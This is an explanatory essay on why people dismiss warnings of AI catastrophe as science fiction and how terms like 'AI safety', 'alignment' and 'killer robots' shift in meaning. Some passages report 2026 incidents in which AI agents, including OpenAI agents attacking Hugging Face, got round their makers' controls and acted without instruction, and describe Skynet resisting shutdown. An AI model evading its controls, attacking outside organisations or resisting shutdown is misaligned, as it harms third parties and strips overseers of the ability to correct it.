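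In another part of the survey, participants read one of four passages. One was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and another was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. One participant complained that their passage was "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But the scenario and the article had similarly small effects on people's views. Only 87 people reached this part, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

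Podcast guests can explain their objections at length. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each opinion down into its premises, including some the speaker left unstated. The paper then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning differed.

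On existential risk, the models classified 7,526 pairs of opposing conclusions as contradictory. On average, 40% of the basic disagreements in a pair were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about current facts, 11% about values, and only about 4% about definitions. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks a fatal failure would leave no second chance.

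Ten optimistic speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another optimistic argument was that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and it doesn't evolve. This challenges the instrumental convergence thesis, so a person who makes it is engaging with the argument for AI risk, even if it might also sound like an objection to film robots.

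However, the method is poorly suited to detecting dismissal as science fiction, because it records a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing. If an optimist says that worried people have seen too many films and a pessimist never mentions films, the method records no disagreement on that point. Koçak and colleagues also caution that the reasons people give in public may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions. Even so, much of the argument between these speakers would remain whatever terms they used.

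### The campaign against "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, took the opposite approach to Sharkey's. They could have used a sober term, but they named their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It launched outside Parliament in London in April 2013 and soon included more than 30 organisations.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and attended their events. Scholars had often asserted that popular culture influences policy, but they had rarely checked by observation. The campaign didn't try to avoid the association with films. Its website carried a 2014 article called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", which Carpenter cites.

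Critics disagreed about what the name would do. A writer in Forbes accused the campaigners of scare tactics. When Carpenter discussed this on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, a reader worried instead that "comic-book like language" would remind people of the Terminator and make it easier for opponents to belittle a serious issue, which is essentially Sharkey's objection. The reply, evidently Carpenter's, was that campaigners had chosen the name mainly to interest the media, and that it seemed to have worked.

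Carpenter had already tested both predictions about the public. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* describes her 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans. Half answered a question about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question, also worded two ways, asked whether they supported a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Overall, 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign, and the wording made almost no difference to either result.

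With 500 people in each group, a gap of up to about six percentage points could easily arise by chance, so the survey could have missed a small effect. Overall support might also barely change if the name frightened some people and made others laugh, because the two effects could cancel out.

Carpenter and Kevin Young looked for differences of this kind in a 2018 paper in *International Studies Quarterly*. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, according to their summary for Good Authority, a political science site. Half said which of several popular films and series they had seen, including some with killer robots, before giving their views on autonomous weapons. The other half gave their views first. If thinking about science fiction affected people's opinions, the two groups' views should have differed.

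They didn't differ significantly, and neither did people who saw the "killer robots" wording and those who saw the alternative. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if the film questions came first. This applied only to the keenest fans. The sample size and wording test closely match those of the 2013 survey, so both papers may use the same data. If so, they count as one test.

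The finding about fans is some evidence against the dismissal claim. If associating warnings with films made people reject them, science fiction fans should have been the least concerned, especially after a reminder of the films. But people choose which films to watch, and fans may differ from other people in ways unrelated to the films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

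What people were told about autonomous weapons mattered more than the label. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary.

None of this rules out an effect on specialists. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate". Scharre wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all without the films. A diplomat who expects colleagues to smirk at "killer robots" may avoid the term even if the public accepts it, and a survey of ordinary Americans can't measure that.

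The case resembles AI catastrophe in that both involve machines that kill people and both attract jokes about the same film. But "killer robots" is almost a literal description, so a listener who pictures an armed machine choosing whom to shoot roughly understands what the campaign wants to ban. "Hostile AI" can make people picture an angry machine, which is a misunderstanding of the usual argument about AI catastrophe.

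People also needed less persuading about the weapons. Several countries already had systems with some autonomy in 2013, and many opponents of the weapons thought that a machine shouldn't decide whether a person dies, a view that doesn't depend on a forecast. To accept a warning about AI catastrophe, people have to believe that much more capable systems are coming and that nobody will be able to control them. Carpenter asked what people wanted, so the answers don't show whether a film association makes a forecast seem less likely. The null result gives some support to strong wording, but it is weak evidence about a phrase like the commenter's.

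### When fiction helps

Fiction might also make a danger easier to grasp. One person in Carpenter's survey who was unsure about autonomous weapons worried about "the terminator in real life" and saw the film as a reason to be careful. *The Day After* seems to have had a similar effect on viewers' fear of nuclear war.

The Terminator films are also less misleading about AI than their reputation suggests. In the second film, the military computer Skynet attacks humanity to protect itself after its operators panic and try to switch it off, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. A speaker could use this example to explain why turning off a dangerous system might not be easy. The robots and the human victory are misleading, because they may lead viewers to think that AI can't hurt anyone without a body, or that people would be able to fight back.

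A film can help with one misunderstanding and worsen another. A speaker who mentions Skynet should add that an AI catastrophe would not require robots. Just reminding people of a film probably has little effect either way. In the experiment by Palm and colleagues, even pictures of menacing film AIs had no effect on support for the technology.

### After the incidents of 2026

Much of this evidence predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked outside organisations without being told to. Rethink Priorities collected its explanations in 2023, Field's survey appeared in 2025, and the podcast interviews end in March 2026.

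In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got round the controls their makers had set, even though they had no bodies and showed no sign of hating anyone. That makes it harder to argue that AI only does what its programmers tell it to. In 2023, however, at most 14% of those who rejected the extinction statement raised objections about control, capability or bodies. The attack has much less bearing on the objection that nuclear war or climate change should come before AI. Sceptics can also point out that Hugging Face contained the intrusion and nobody died.

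Engagious's focus groups give the most direct indication that the incident changed minds, but they don't show by how much. Most participants learned of the attack from the script, however, and an incident can't make people less dismissive if they don't know it happened.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the 2023 survey with a new sample. They could ask about the same statement, collect people's reasons, and count how many still mention films or say that AI will always stay under human control. They should also ask whether people have heard of the incidents. If fewer people raise those two objections but just as many reject the statement, the incidents will have changed the reasons people give without making the warning more persuasive.

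People can also dismiss a warning about a real event as publicity. The reader who compared Hugging Face's disclosure to a Terminator film was responding to an event that had happened, so the comparison was no reason to doubt it. The commentators who suspected a publicity stunt in the British incident, however, did doubt the warning. People who think that AI companies exaggerate the danger to impress customers can dismiss a warning without comparing it to science fiction, and they may distrust a calm phrase from those companies as much as an alarming one.

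## Whether a term keeps its meaning once others adopt it

Even if someone found a term that conveyed the scale of an AI catastrophe without sounding like science fiction, it might stop doing so once other people adopted it. Participants in the 2017 thread raised two versions of this worry.

The term "AI accidents" might acquire the bad associations of "AI risk" through the euphemism treadmill. People replace a word because it has unpleasant associations, but these come from the thing itself and soon attach to the new word. "Toilet" was once a polite term, and many people now ask for the bathroom instead. If listeners smirk at "AI risk" because they find it absurd that a machine could kill everyone, they will smirk at "AI accidents" once they learn that it includes the same idea.

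Another participant worried about dilution, in which a word stays the same but its meaning changes. He recalled that chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology when that field was attracting money, and expected computer science departments to do the same with "AI safety" if governments began to fund it. Sharkey doubted that AI safety would ever be attractive enough for this to matter much.

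It is hard to find a term that avoids ridicule and also keeps its meaning once others adopt it. A vague, pleasant term may avoid ridicule for a while, but almost anyone can use it for their own purposes. A term that mentions extinction is harder to repurpose, but listeners who find the idea ridiculous will notice it immediately.

### What happened to nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and warned that runaway copying could reduce the Earth to "gray goo". The field began much as AI safety did, with a few futurists and a catastrophe that sounded like science fiction. Drexler acknowledged in *From Nanotech to Zettatech* in 2003 that a Japanese author had already used the word in the early 1970s for, among other things,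 precision glass polishing.

*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traced what happened next through interviews, congressional hearings, news reports and 52 issues of the newsletter of Drexler's institute. The futurists' stories made politicians and the public receptive to the idea. Scientists then applied the name to a wide range of existing research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres, and in 2000 the US government launched a National Nanotechnology Initiative. Futurists stopped appearing at the hearings after 2003.

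By 2004 federal agencies were giving out almost a billion dollars a year for nanotechnology, according to *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), although the main commercial products so far were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics. McCray thought the vagueness of the word "nanotechnology" was one of its strengths. The New Atlantis, an American journal, later reported that none of the federal money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed.

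Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that a vastly broadened definition of the term had let specialists lend glamour to unrelated research, and that the resulting coalition feared public concern about the dangers of his original idea. McCray also describes how scientists worked hard to separate their research from visions that seemed closer to science fiction. They kept the word but dropped its embarrassing meaning, which is the reverse of the euphemism treadmill, where people keep finding new words for the same thing.

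Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, found that the futurists and government officials at the centre of the nanotechnology field had widened it themselves to gain money and cultural influence. They tried to narrow it again after the money attracted entrepreneurs, service providers and scientists who also claimed to belong. Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, in *Hedging Your Bets*, compared companies' technical capabilities with their executives' use of the nanotechnology label and found that capabilities alone couldn't explain who used it.

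The 2017 commenter was therefore right that other work had taken over the name. It is less clear that Drexler lost his funding because of this. Some critics thought his machines would violate basic physical laws and would probably have opposed funding them under any name. Drexler proposed a new term, "zettatech", but it never caught on.

### "AI safety" as a euphemism

In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 podcast interview, Critch recalled that people worried about extinction from AI began using the broad term "AI safety" around 2015 and 2016 as a euphemism for preventing human extinction. Computer scientists seldom discussed harm of any kind then, and he wasn't sure the euphemism had been a mistake. He suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous. The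 paper still makes perfect sense when read that way, which helps to explain why it made the subject respectable.

By 2020 Critch thought that using "AI safety" as a euphemism had become a real problem. He often heard people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which must confuse engineers who work on preventing crashes. The euphemism was also less necessary by then. Critch guessed that at least 30% of the researchers at a large AI conference would accept, or at least be open to, the idea that AI might destroy humanity, compared with almost none six years earlier. He called this a very rough impression, and it came from people who were polite enough to discuss the subject with him.

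The rise of chatbots widened the meaning of "safety" further. A safety test of a language model may now check for hate speech as well as for instructions on making a dangerous chemical, and the same filters can screen for both. David Krueger, who wrote the ARCHES agenda with Critch, notes that racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on these models.

This gave people a second reason to dislike "AI safety". Some already thought it sounded crazy because they associated it with extinction. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests now also associate it with "wokeness", and use that association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He isn't sure how well this has worked. If he is right, dilution can start the euphemism treadmill, because a term that covers more kinds of work gives more people a reason to dislike it.

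### From safety to alignment

As the meaning of "safety" widened, many people who were mainly worried about extinction switched to "alignment". The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014, and people at MIRI soon took up the phrase. By the summer of 2018 the field had an alignment newsletter and an online Alignment Forum. Russell later preferred to write about the problem of control. "Alignment" was also harder for outsiders to understand, so a lecturer who taught the subject to economics students still preferred "AI safety".

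In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger described "AI alignment" as the more popular term and the more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is only one conversation, but Nate Soares had also noticed the meaning of "alignment" shifting and thought he might soon need another word.

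"Alignment" was easy to dilute because it also describes something companies want to sell. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which could be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A company that trains a chatbot to do what its customers want can meet this definition without considering extinction.

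Critch had a deeper objection, which the blogger jbkjr summarised in October 2020 in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. Many AI systems could each serve their own users faithfully and still cause human extinction between them. jbkjr compares this to pollution, where drivers get to work on time but everyone shares the damage from their exhaust. On this view, "alignment" was never quite the right name for preventing extinction, even before companies adopted it.

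### More exact names

Some people tried to keep the word "safety" by dividing the field into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger objected that this assumed existential risk was far away. That assumption looks less plausible as AI advances, and a funder could reasonably postpone work that even its supporters call long-term.

"AGI safety" avoids mentioning time. One supporter called it "plausibly the least bad option", and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan uses the phrase in its title. However, the plan also covers deliberate misuse by people, so "AGI safety" doesn't reliably mean preventing machines from escaping human control. The term indicates how capable the machine is, but not how great the harm could be.

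Critch and Krueger favoured the term "AI existential safety", which conveys the scale. Critch thought "safety" normally refers to harm at a particular place and time, such as a car crash, while humanity could destroy itself over years through the actions of many people and machines. He wanted "existential" to refer only to extinction, because people can agree on what extinction is without deciding which other futures would be as bad. He called the other large dangers "societal-scale risks".

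Some writers used the term. The October 2020 blog post adopted Critch's distinction, and Burden et al. made "AI existential safety" the name of the field. Their definition, however, was preventing risks at least comparable to extinction in moral significance, which could include disasters that people survive. Within three years the term therefore had two meanings, though both clearly excluded smaller problems such as car crashes.

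"AI existential safety" never replaced "AI safety". Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, recalls that Yarin Gal, who held the same post, used "AI safety" to describe his own field but not the longer term. This suggests that the longer term had kept its meaning, since Gal could tell that it didn't describe his work. Krueger adds that many people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety again, although it still covers other concerns.

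### The case for a broad meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think the field should welcome the broad meaning of "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe.

They argue in part that the narrow meaning doesn't fit the work. Many central projects, such as finding out how a model reaches its answers, apply to small and large dangers alike. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. If two papers reported similar experiments, only the one that mentioned future catastrophes would count as safety research under the narrow definition.

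Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the broad meaning would prevent more harm. A field that considers only catastrophes overlooks other problems and excludes people who know how to solve them. Such a field may also help companies with "safety-washing", which is talking about safety while resisting effective regulation. Calling the narrow field "AGI safety" wouldn't satisfy them, because they object to the field's boundary as well as its name. They want conferences to accept both kinds of work and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

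*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that tying "AI safety" to existential risk may exclude researchers who came to safety for other reasons, give the public a false idea of the field, and turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. The last point is close to Sharkey's argument for the term "AI accidents".

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, to find out what AI safety research covers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly, and these fell into the smallest of the eight categories. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety.

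The review probably makes the field look broader than the worried researchers would recognise. It searched databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is an everyday term in statistics. The reviewers excluded papers that did not cite a clear need for safe AI as a motive. But, as they acknowledge, they also left out online forums such as LessWrong and most work without peer review, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Their search ended in November 2023. The results show that plenty of research fits the broad meaning, but they don't show whether the name should cover all of it.

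People who fear extinction can reply that a broad name lets an institution claim to work on AI safety while neglecting the largest risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate a similar objection and answer that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it reduced harm more effectively than other work, although they suspect it wouldn't.

Their answer assumes that the field ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Institutions also like projects they can finish and measure, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. A company could hire more people to stop its chatbot from insulting users, truthfully report that it had doubled its safety team, and still do nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of a more capable system. The nanotechnology money went to other research in much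 the same way, without anyone having to lie.

Companies can therefore misuse either meaning. The broad one is better for deciding who may attend a conference or advise a government. But a funder that adopts it should show in its budget how much money goes to each kind of danger, because the name doesn't distinguish between them.

### Two governments drop "safety"

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It added the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

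The change partly reversed the dilution of "safety", since it excluded one of the subjects that chatbots had added to it. But "security" suggests attackers, so it fits less well when a system causes harm that nobody wanted. The institute kept studying such systems, including in its investigation of unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 2026.

The US government went further in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre's duties still included assessing risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

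Both governments kept some work on severe dangers while removing "safety" from the name, as the euphemism treadmill would predict. But they also changed what they wanted the institutes to do. The American name now includes "innovation", and an official who took that seriously might well weigh a danger differently.

### Longer phrases in use

A phrase that states its scale should be harder to dilute. A company could hardly claim that its filter for rude language prevents "global catastrophic AI accidents". The word in that phrase most open to dilution is "catastrophic", since some legal thresholds for it are already as low as 50 deaths. The broader term "AI accidents" has no narrow meaning to lose, because Sharkey's definition includes car crashes from the start.

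A long phrase is more likely to lose meaning through abbreviation. Drexler's supporters had a more specific name, "molecular nanotechnology", but the government programme used "nanotechnology". "The value alignment problem" became "alignment", which no longer suggests that anyone's values are involved. Even Krueger shortens "AI existential safety" to "AI x-safety", which outsiders are unlikely to understand.

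If "global catastrophic AI accidents" were shortened to "AI accidents" in the same way, only people who remembered the full phrase would still think of a worldwide disaster. A speaker can reduce the confusion by describing the scale in ordinary words each time, such as "an accident with AI that could kill millions of people".
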